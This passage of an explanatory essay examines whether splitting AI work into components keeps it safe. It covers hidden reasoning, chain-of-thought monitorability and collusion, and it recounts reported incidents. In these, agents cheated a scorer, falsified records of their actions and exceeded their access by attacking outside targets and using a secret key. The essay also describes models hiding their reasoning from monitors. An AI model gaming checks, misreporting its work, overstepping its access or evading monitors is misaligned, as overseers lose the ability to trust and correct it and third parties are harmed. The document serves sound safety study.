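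In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists open agency as one way to make AI systems more transparent. He describes it as building more transparent agents out of components that remain black boxes. Transparency matters in his account because developers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would refuse a real opportunity to seize control. They have to infer this from how it behaves when less is at stake, which is harder when they can't see how it thinks.

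Carlsmith compares such an agent to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but an outsider who could read every memo about the company's plans would understand the company much better than she understands any person in it. This works only if the memos give the real reasons for what the company does.

Carlsmith has two doubts about open agency. First, an extremely capable system may need to think in ways that people can't follow, so it might be impossible to keep the important reasoning in readable messages. Second, even if it is possible, it may put developers at too great a disadvantage. A rival that trained the whole system together and let its parts share a memory no person can read might reach the same level of ability sooner. Carlsmith expects the disadvantage to be significant and to grow as developers push more of the important thinking into the readable part.

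He thinks the method may sometimes be worth using despite this drawback. Some customers will want systems they can inspect and steer. Even if the method is too slow for everyday use, a small amount of very expensive work from a trusted advanced AI could help people make other systems safe. This standard is lower than that of Soares, who wanted a system strong enough to protect the world from less careful projects. It is also easier to meet, since the trusted system doesn't have to outcompete others if its main job is to help with research.

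Carlsmith worries that a component might still go rogue, alone or with others. One precaution is to use components that can't do the planning this would require. If every employee of the imaginary corporation were a copy of GPT-4 that wrote text people could read, he thinks one might be fairly confident that none of them was plotting to defect later. If the components are more capable, developers can try to make sure that the readable text contains the reasoning that matters. They might paraphrase messages to destroy any hidden signals, or change a step in the written reasoning and see whether the system's behaviour changes as it should. Which precaution is available depends on how much reasoning a component can do internally before it writes anything down.

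## How much can a single component do today without showing its reasoning?

Today's models are much stronger than the GPT-4 copies in Carlsmith's imaginary corporation. Researchers have begun to measure how much thinking a model can do without writing any of it down. The results bear on the claim that a component that does a lot of the thinking is dangerous by itself, because people can check a model's thinking only if it leaves some record.

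### One pass, one answer, one run

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the network runs once from its first layer to its last, which is called a pass. An outsider sees the text that went in and the token that came out. The developers can also record the unlabelled numbers computed in between.

A model makes many passes to write an answer. Most current models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in words, and each new token can build on everything written so far. A reader can follow this reasoning if the developer shows it, but outside users may get only a summary or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety testing of the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found up to 80% of the summaries missing on long simulated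 cybersecurity tasks.

An agent run may contain hundreds of written answers. The model works for hours, running commands and reading the results, and an outsider can inspect these actions as well as the answers. Few people have time to read the whole record, so developers use other models to monitor it.

Each call in the Towers of Hanoi system produced a short written answer, while each of Anthropic's research subagents completed a whole run. Both count as components, but they differ greatly in how much they do and how much of it anyone can read.

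### Recalling several facts in one pass

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that chain together several facts, each called a hop, and made them answer immediately, without writing out a chain of thought (CoT). One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but it writes only the final answer. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

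| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress wasn't perfectly steady.

Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question to Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. This filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the network more places to calculate before it replies. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on questions that required two facts and from 18% to 34% on those that required three. Greenblatt had earlier found that filler also helps with mathematics. Filler hadn't helped GPT-3 in EleutherAI's tests, so later models seem to have acquired the ability to use it.

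Part of the difficulty is remembering the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time. His figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. He discouraged it from reasoning and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without his seeing it.

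These abilities were in doubt until recently. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models couldn't combine two invented facts they had learned through fine-tuning, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts without writing anything. One of his tests was adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 gave the right total in all 128 attempts.

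GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains of reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani compared the two models on 24 prompts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, running each prompt at least 20 times. To answer one question, a model had to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was always right, and Sol was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the last capital city down the Danube instead of naming it, Astra scored 70% and Sol scored zero. When the question also replaced "the Danube" with "the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace", Astra's score dropped to 20%.

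Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. His test was informal and had few questions, but he wrote many of them himself, so Astra is unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

### Half an hour of mathematics

Another way to measure unwritten reasoning is by how long the same problem takes a person. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, see which ones the model gets right, and fit a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

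P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, and h is therefore called its 50% time horizon.

AISI measured this time horizon on competition mathematics, with no written reasoning allowed. OpenAI reports that the result was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. That is about three doublings from one model to the next, while Subramani describes the earlier trend as one doubling a year. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make its figure too high.

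*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 37 tests that include puzzles, programming and science questions. On a set of 897 competition problems, apparently Greenblatt's, GPT-5.5 got 39% right and Astra 77%. Adding filler numbers raised scores by as much as 12 points.

But Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, so those tests couldn't show where its ability ends. For the 31 tests with short answers, the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests, of tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a likely range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their figure for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

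One reader objected to counting imaginary failures on tasks of two to four hours, because Astra might well have solved some of them. He preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined time horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. That seems the safer reading, because Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, but more than two hours on a test of spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. The median over the sixteen tests with usable estimates of their own was two or three minutes, although this leaves out many of the tests that Astra found easiest. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites the researchers' earlier forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even so, Astra has probably already passed at least the lower figure.

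A 50% horizon also says little about reliable work. To find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, set P to 0.8, which gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, or

t = h / 4^(1/β)

With the fitted values of 18.7 minutes for h and 0.554 for β, this comes to about a minute and a half. The same curve gives a 20% chance of success at nearly four hours, though that part of it depends heavily on the imaginary tests. The shorter time is relevant to a designer who wants dependable components, but the longer one matters to someone worried about a single successful plot, because one success in five may be enough. The smallest useful component and the largest safe one therefore have to be estimated at different success rates.

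If one of the fifteen-minute workers in Ought's tree gets a mathematics problem, Astra may be able to do that worker's whole job in one pass about half the time, without writing any reasoning. Splitting work very finely can then make each component's thinking harder to see, because the only readable record would be the questions and answers that pass between components.

### Why hidden reasoning has a limit

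A pass has a fixed number of layers, and the calculation can't go back to an earlier one. This limits how many steps can follow one another before the model writes something. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the longest chain of such steps opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a rule for calculating it in a standard model with L layers, d numbers in each layer's internal state and n tokens of text:

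depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, so doubling the amount of numbers requires only one more step. A model with 100 layers, 8,192 numbers per layer and 131,072 tokens of text would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600.

Writing a longer chain of thought or sending text to other components doesn't increase this depth, because a person could read what the model is doing at every word. By this measure, a tree of a million calls that communicate in English has no more hidden depth than one pass. If a model instead fed its internal numbers back into itself for 10,000 steps, the depth would be 86 million. Hidden depth would also build up if components sent each other such numbers.

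Depth has grown slowly in ordinary models. Redwood Research estimates that it rises with about the eighth root of the computing power used in training. That computing power has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and double every three to four years.

Astra's results don't fit this slow growth. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its calculation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet it follows much longer chains of facts. This may be because Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before producing a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that it uses three or four loops, whereas academic researchers have trained a small model with up to 32. Subramani suggests that looping lets the network look up one fact stored in its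 early layers and then return for the next. The network could also carry much more information from one loop to the next than a single word can.

Raschka, who has analysed the reports about Astra's design, notes that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds calculation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers do, and a larger model might also need to write out less of its reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

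Depth is therefore a useful warning of large changes in design, but a poor guide to what a particular model can do. Redwood Research calls it an imperfect proxy. The depth measure also counts written reasoning as readable even if later training has made it hard to understand.

### What written reasoning reveals

A model that can't finish a problem in one pass has to write down intermediate results, and anyone who reads them learns something about how it reached the answer. Korbak and colleagues argued for this kind of oversight in July 2025. Developers now measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually another model, can tell from the available record what a model did.

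In one kind of test, OpenAI adds a hint to a question and checks whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI compares monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both.

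At most lengths, Astra's chain of thought gave the monitor less evidence than Sol's did, mainly because Astra often wrote a short chain of thought, or almost none, and left out what the monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when both models wrote at length, but some remained. On some health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them as if it had reached them independently, so a reader would have had trouble telling that the opinion mattered.

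Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about their written reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Asked a question about a historical official and told to think about anything else, Astra described a mug on a sunlit desk and then gave the right answer, so what it wrote had nothing to do with how it found the answer.

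This worked because the question was easy enough to answer without written reasoning. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while doing a programming job. These problems needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. A monitor that could read both the reasoning and the actions caught it every time. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside text about something else.

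In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitorability has fallen but stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests with such instructions. It also calls for ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. AISI found that people could usually understand Astra's reasoning, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. AISI didn't test whether Astra could evade monitors.

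Written reasoning is most informative about work that is too long for a model to do silently. It is still a strong check on a plan that takes a day to work out, but a much weaker one on a quick decision to do a job badly. The range of jobs that a model can do silently is also growing.

### Hours of work in one run

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, applies the same kind of curve to whole agent runs, in which models may write and use tools freely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Similar methods therefore give horizons of minutes for a single pass without written reasoning and at least two working days for a full agent run.

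The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR changed its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The upward trend is clearer than any single estimate. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted.

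These horizons measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works or whether it could run a company for two days. But they do show that a designer who gives one component a whole run may be giving it more work than anyone could easily check. The run does at least leave a detailed record. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could see a model's actions detected sabotage far more often than monitors that could read only its reasoning. Destructive actions tend to be obvious, but deliberately poor research is hard to tell from an honest failure.

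### Ability, motive, knowledge and access

A component that does a lot of unseen work isn't necessarily dangerous. To do serious harm on purpose, it needs the ability, a motive, enough knowledge of its situation to see how and when to act, and access to something it can affect. A malicious user can supply the motive, and accidental harm requires only ability and access.

Developers' own danger thresholds give some of the best evidence about what a model can do. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is above High. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also rated it High for biological and chemical risks, but below High for its ability to improve AI systems. These ratings don't measure what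 the model would choose to do.

Decomposition can limit how much of this ability a component can use. A one-minute call with no tools can't search a network for flaws. But the ability is still in the model and becomes usable again as soon as someone provides more time and better tools.

Nobody knows how much hidden thinking deliberate harm requires. Subramani guesses that doing badly on a test on purpose might take three hops or fewer, while escaping from a developer's control would take a great many. He admits he doesn't know how to do such things. Readers of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* disagreed with each other about this. One thought four minutes was plenty of time to wonder about escaping and look for harmless-seeming first steps, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long job. Another thought even an hour wouldn't be enough for long-term planning if developers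 were moderately competent. Redwood Research's account of depth partly supports the second reader, because many short stretches of hidden thought don't add up to one long one unless the model writes its conclusions down.

Splitting up the work doesn't change the network or any aims it learned in training. The evidence about Astra's motives is mixed but mostly better than for Sol. OpenAI had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task and a broad interpretation of what the user allowed.

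AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. This looks more like overeagerness than a secret plan, though it would do the same damage to a real target. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low rates of misbehaviour. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high setting, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

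That awareness is part of a model's knowledge of its situation, which decomposition can only partly restrict. A model given only a small subtask may not know what its answer is for, but it can still pick up clues. In the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A shorter prompt contains fewer clues, but it can't remove what the model learned in training about AI companies and their testing methods.

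Access is the condition that designers can control most directly, since ordinary software can decide which files, tools and networks a component may use. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in the settings of a running service and used it to read messages without clear permission. A component that received only the notification records could not have done this, whatever its motives. OpenAI also relies on access limits. Its *Path to Astra* announced that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

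The largest piece of work a model can safely do therefore depends on what the model can access. The same model might be safe for a day's work in a sealed environment but unsafe for ten minutes with an administrator's password. A capable model need not be dangerous in every role, though critics are right that decomposition doesn't make the model itself harmless. Limits on access also have to cover how a component's output is used, because a model with no tools can still affect the world if a person or another program acts on its answer.

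## Can components that are each safe form a dangerous system?

In a decomposed system, each component's answer usually goes to another component that acts on it, so safety also depends on what the components do together. A neural network is the extreme case of decomposition. It consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations, such as replacing a negative number with zero. A standard model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion of these operations for each token it writes. Each operation is harmless and simple enough for a schoolchild to check, but the model as a whole is still a black box.

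This shows that the condition set out earlier, that the smallest useful piece must be no larger than the largest safe piece, is not enough. A model divided into its multiplications and additions does exactly what the undivided model does, so the smallest useful piece is a single multiplication. No single multiplication is dangerous, so every model meets the condition, but dividing a model this way doesn't make it safer. A designer also needs some reason to think that the whole will be safe if the pieces are.

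### Properties that don't carry over

Wentworth, who compared HCH to a bureaucracy, argues that the properties of components often don't carry over to the whole system. He knows how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network from scratch, but he still doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network. Similarly, a system built from mere tools may not be a mere tool itself. A transistor has no plans and isn't trying to trick anyone, but if AI agents are possible at all, people can build them out of transistors.

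He treats alignment and corrigibility a little differently, because the members of an organisation can look after the whole. If they all want the organisation to stay under human control and can predict how it will behave, each of them can act to keep it there. This fails when the members can't see what the whole organisation is doing, as with Yudkowsky's kind people who each perform one step of a vast calculation. The lack of context that is supposed to stop a worker from steering the final recommendation also stops her from noticing that it is harmful.

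Wentworth gives the example of a person who supervises one logic gate, a tiny circuit that combines a few ones and zeros. She could watch the gate throughout a program's run and confirm that it did nothing suspicious, but this would do almost nothing to stop the program from being malicious. He has the same doubt about hiring ten thousand researchers to each explain one small circuit in a neural network. As the number of pieces grows, more of the problem lies in how they fit together.

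A researcher at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, argues that a single neuron can't be deceptively aligned, but that analysing a model one neuron at a time would miss any deception in it, because deception lies in how the neurons interact. He concludes that each piece must be harmless and also unable to coordinate with the others. One way to achieve this is to look for pieces that are simple and independent, much as voting works only if the voters' errors are independent. Neurons are simple enough, but they aren't independent because their behaviour is correlated.

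An inspector may learn little from examining one component. In a toy example, one component outputs random digits. A second component sees them and outputs the digits that must be added to them to give a stolen password, keeping only the last digit of each sum. If the password has a 7 where the first component outputs 9, the second outputs 8, because 9 + 8 = 17. Each list of digits is perfectly random by itself, so an inspector who sees only one will find nothing, but anyone who has both can recover the password by adding them.

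### Factories and operating systems

Ivan Vendrov replied to Wentworth that supporters of factored cognition would agree with most of this. They think people can choose to combine understandable pieces into an understandable whole, though not every combination is understandable. Existing examples include chip factories with billions of components, the Linux operating system with its tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations with millions of soldiers. Vendrov sees the remaining work as more engineering than research. He worries that equally powerful systems that nobody understands might be much easier to build.

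Another reader doubted that people understand such examples well enough. Anyone can say in general terms what a factory does, but anyone can also say that a neural network learns, and knowing that doesn't ensure the network is safe. Linux supports both positions, because its programmers can trace a fault but keep discovering security holes. They can trace faults because people designed the parts and decided what each passes to the others. Vendrov's examples therefore support cognitive decomposition, in which people choose the questions, more than they support a group of trained models whose interactions nobody designed.

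A third reader suggested that the dispute is about interfaces. A large network of aligned components can probably stay aligned if the components affect one another only in limited and predictable ways, and people hopeful about HCH tend to think that ordinary language is good enough for this. Wentworth accepted the description, but said it had never occurred to him that anyone would consider language a good interface. He explained that although people seldom disagree about what "tree" means, clients often fail to tell a seller what they want.

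Safety engineers can study interactions between components using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They map the system's controllers, the processes they control and the feedback they receive, then work out how each controller could make the whole system unsafe. An engineer could draw such a map for a system of AI services, but nobody can yet draw one for the inside of a trained network.

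### Thinking on paper

Christiano and Alfour discussed a similar problem in December 2022, starting from a single model. Christiano had described a planning AI, trained on ratings of its plans, and a supervising AI that helps people rate them. Alfour imagined a case where the supervisor can judge plans that reach one day ahead, but the planner becomes able to plan years ahead. The planner then proposes something disastrous, and the supervisor and the people approve it. Christiano asked why the planner would gain this ability and the supervisor would not. In his version, the two are parts of one network and learn from the same data, and if the planner uses a calculator, the supervisor also receives the result.

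Alfour was more worried about what happens outside the network. A model that takes notes, uses tools and acts in the world becomes part of a larger system, and more and more of the thinking happens there. Christiano agreed that even pencil and paper can allow kinds of thinking that don't occur in the model alone, as in the earlier example of a model with a notepad. He found this more plausible for a network that runs trillions of times in parallel than for one running by itself. Alfour expected models to have workspaces much bigger than a sheet of paper. He concluded that interpretability would at best show how models represent their tools and one another, and would miss the thinking that does the harm.

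Christiano's main reply was that this argument only moves the difficulty to a later step. Alfour argues that the AI people build (step 1) is hard to align because it will build, or become part of, a later system (step 2) that it can't align. But if step 2 is hard to align only because of step 3, the source of the difficulty is still unexplained. People and their supervising AI would also rate the planner's proposals partly by their effects on later systems, so an aligned planner would try to avoid losing control of those systems.

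Alfour replied that speech, writing, states and markets had each changed what people were collectively working towards, and that AI systems could go through such changes much faster. Christiano thought AI systems would also get faster at dealing with these changes. He agreed that adversarial training and interpretability don't help much with this danger, and he regarded it largely as a problem for future AIs to solve, provided that people had aligned those AIs first.

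His reply counts against the claim that alignment must fail at some later step. It is less reassuring about systems whose components are too limited to recognize what they are doing together, because no component would detect that anything needed correcting. People can read notes, unlike the numbers inside a network, but they might read every page and still not find what is wrong.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

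In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in experiments on debate, a relative of IDA. Two debaters defend different answers to a question that is too hard for the judge. They break their arguments into smaller claims and focus on one disputed claim after another until they reach one the judge can decide. Researchers hoped that a dishonest debater would have to include a false claim somewhere, and that the honest one would lead the judge to it.

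In trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. She starts with the answer she has to defend and picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The claim should probably be true if her answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. By the end, she is either defending something true or relying on many reasonable-sounding falsehoods. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for all the physics questions they used, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

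A simpler example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody has found. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A liar who wants to deny that it has prime factors can choose a number X and make two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but she can't reliably say which without learning where the factors are. If she guesses, the liar splits the range she picked in two and makes the same claims about each half. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the liar's argument looks so unlike a good one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest arguments, which could also be long and fail if a single step was wrong. In their honest examples, the judge often had to be at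 least 99% confident about a step to favour the right side.

Checking jobs at random doesn't help much when a single error can make the conclusion wrong. Suppose one of the 11,111 jobs in the fifteen-minute tree contains the fatal error. An inspector who checks 100 jobs has a 0.9% chance of finding it, and would have to check 10,000 for a 90% chance. An argument that can tolerate some errors is much easier to check. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least 5% of the jobs are wrong, 100 random checks will find a bad job more than 99% of the time when the conclusion is wrong.

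Barnes and Christiano believe this may be an important limit on both debate and IDA, since many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust. The problem also weakens one of the main benefits supporters hoped to get from decomposition, because people may be able to check any piece they like, and find nearly all of them sound, without learning whether they can trust the answer.

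### Betting on probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025; revised July 2026) offers a partial solution. One AI, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the flaw. Alice then chooses an estimate she considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and supports this with further subclaims. Human judgement settles the dispute at the last level. Alice is rewarded only if she got the direction right, and the size of the reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was.

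Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the next round again has one flaw hidden among ten subclaims, he is off by about one point. In ordinary debate the hidden flaw protected the liar, but here Alice gains little from it because she doesn't know where it is either.

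The method can also penalise an honest Alice if her argument is delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, which they measure with a number ρ. If each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, then

P(main answer changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If she picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being discredited and the majority is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps to be right has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk for the conclusion.

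With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who has a stable argument, and who can correctly answer every question in it, can expect a payoff of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

For four levels, this is about one in a thousand if ρ is 4 and one in 100,000 if ρ is 10. If Alice's answers are always wrong, her expected payoff is at most a small amount η, which Bob can reduce by computing more. He has to reduce η below the honest payoff to tell the two cases apart, and his work grows in proportion to 1/η². His work also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, but about a billion for the ten used in the fifteen-minute tree.

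The guarantee is deliberately one-sided. Bob can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, but the method also rejects true arguments that nobody can put into a stable form. This seems acceptable in empirical science, where a conclusion often rests on many pieces of evidence. It is more of a problem for a computer program that a single bug can ruin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice would then have to supply enough overlapping tests to make the program's correctness likely even if any one test is doubtful. The main theorem in an earlier version of their paper contained an error, which three of them found and corrected. The result is mathematical, and it is not yet known whether trained models would learn to debate this way.

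### Can designers prevent collusion?

Debate works only if the two AIs try to beat each other. They might cooperate against the judge instead, and many researchers have assumed that highly capable AIs would. Drexler disputed this in his 2019 report and again in a 2022 essay. He doesn't assume that the components are trustworthy. He treats each as something that might take part in a deception, and asks which arrangements would make the deception fail:

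| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| only a few components have to take part | many have to take part |
| it succeeds even if some refuse | one refusal ruins it |
| the components have similar histories and objectives | they differ, and some have opposing objectives |
| any component can contact any other | messages can follow only a few routes |
| they deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | each makes a single decision and sees little |
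| they all know that these conditions hold | they don't share this knowledge |

Drexler argues that engineers would often choose the arrangements on the right anyway. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, independent critics catch more mistakes, and a model that keeps no memory between jobs gives more consistent results. Suppose a deception succeeds only if every critic fails to report it, and each critic independently reports it 20% of the time. The deception would succeed about 11% of the time with ten critics and about 1% of the time with twenty. If the critics are copies of one model that always make the same decision, it would succeed 80% of the time, however many there are.

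Yudkowsky objected that if twenty entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to expect to stop them. They might predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate without making an agreement. People couldn't join in because they can't predict the AIs' reasoning in the same way. Drexler asked for an argument that every possible arrangement fails, since he claims only that some succeed. Yudkowsky didn't think anyone would produce a formal proof. He accepted that designers might keep weaker AIs from cooperating but, like Soares, doubted that weak AIs could protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler replied that systems with bounded tasks could help people design and build strong defences first.

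Yudkowsky also pointed out that using AIs to catch one another's lies has the drawback of making them think about minds and deception. He would rather build one AI that thinks about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. The drawback he identified is a good reason to be careful with critics and debaters, but his alternative only works if we can read enough of the AI's thoughts to trigger the alarm.

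Another reader questioned whether large numbers make a conspiracy harder, noting that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder among humans too. They were describing different kinds of plot. Each new critic makes it harder to carry out a plot that needs every critic's silence, but if a plot needs only twenty volunteers, adding components makes them easier to find. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler restates his question in terms of incentives, asking what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish superintelligent AI.

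### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside organisations each published findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) for METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what the agents did and why.

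OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, on a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. It intended to isolate them completely from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, they noticed signs of other agents and found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

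The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers. Greenblatt (2026) notes that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked for every task. But they expected, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found disguised commands in about 7% of the records they evaluated, all on a small scale.

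The agents divided the work among themselves, though no one had designed a structure for them. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator. Together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some tried experiments that put their own tasks at risk. This is striking evidence that AI agents can divide difficult work, although each was a capable general model with far more than fifteen minutes to think.

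Most of the conditions in the incident were ones Drexler says make collusion easier, so it doesn't refute him. The agents came from one developer, had a common objective, could message one another freely, and could see what others had done over several days. The attack didn't need every agent, so it made no difference that about 500 on the message board stayed out. The incident also doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's idea of cooperation without communication, because the agents communicated constantly. It does count against Drexler's claim that designers can easily put the safer conditions in place, because the agents sent 70,000 messages even though OpenAI had intended them not to communicate at all.

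Many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they found one another, so this isn't a clean example of safe parts forming a dangerous whole, either. The group added scale, persistence and specialised roles, which turned individual cheating into an attack on another company. A safety test that ran one agent at a time might have revealed the cheating, but it couldn't have revealed what the agents would do together.

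The investigation also showed how hard it is to read a large system's records, even when they are mostly in words. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to read about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, each extremely long. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they knew their data didn't include all the relevant activity.

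Cotra (2026) writes in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that she had expected the incident to involve a few agents that happened to escape separately. She was especially surprised that agents helped the group when this did nothing for their own tasks. In her judgement, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which she thinks could begin with agents secretly maintaining a foothold inside an AI company. She adds that these agents tried hard to hide from the scorer but not very hard to hide from people. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that each system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This fits much of what happened, but it doesn't explain why some agents risked their own tasks for the others.

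### Making systems of many agents safe

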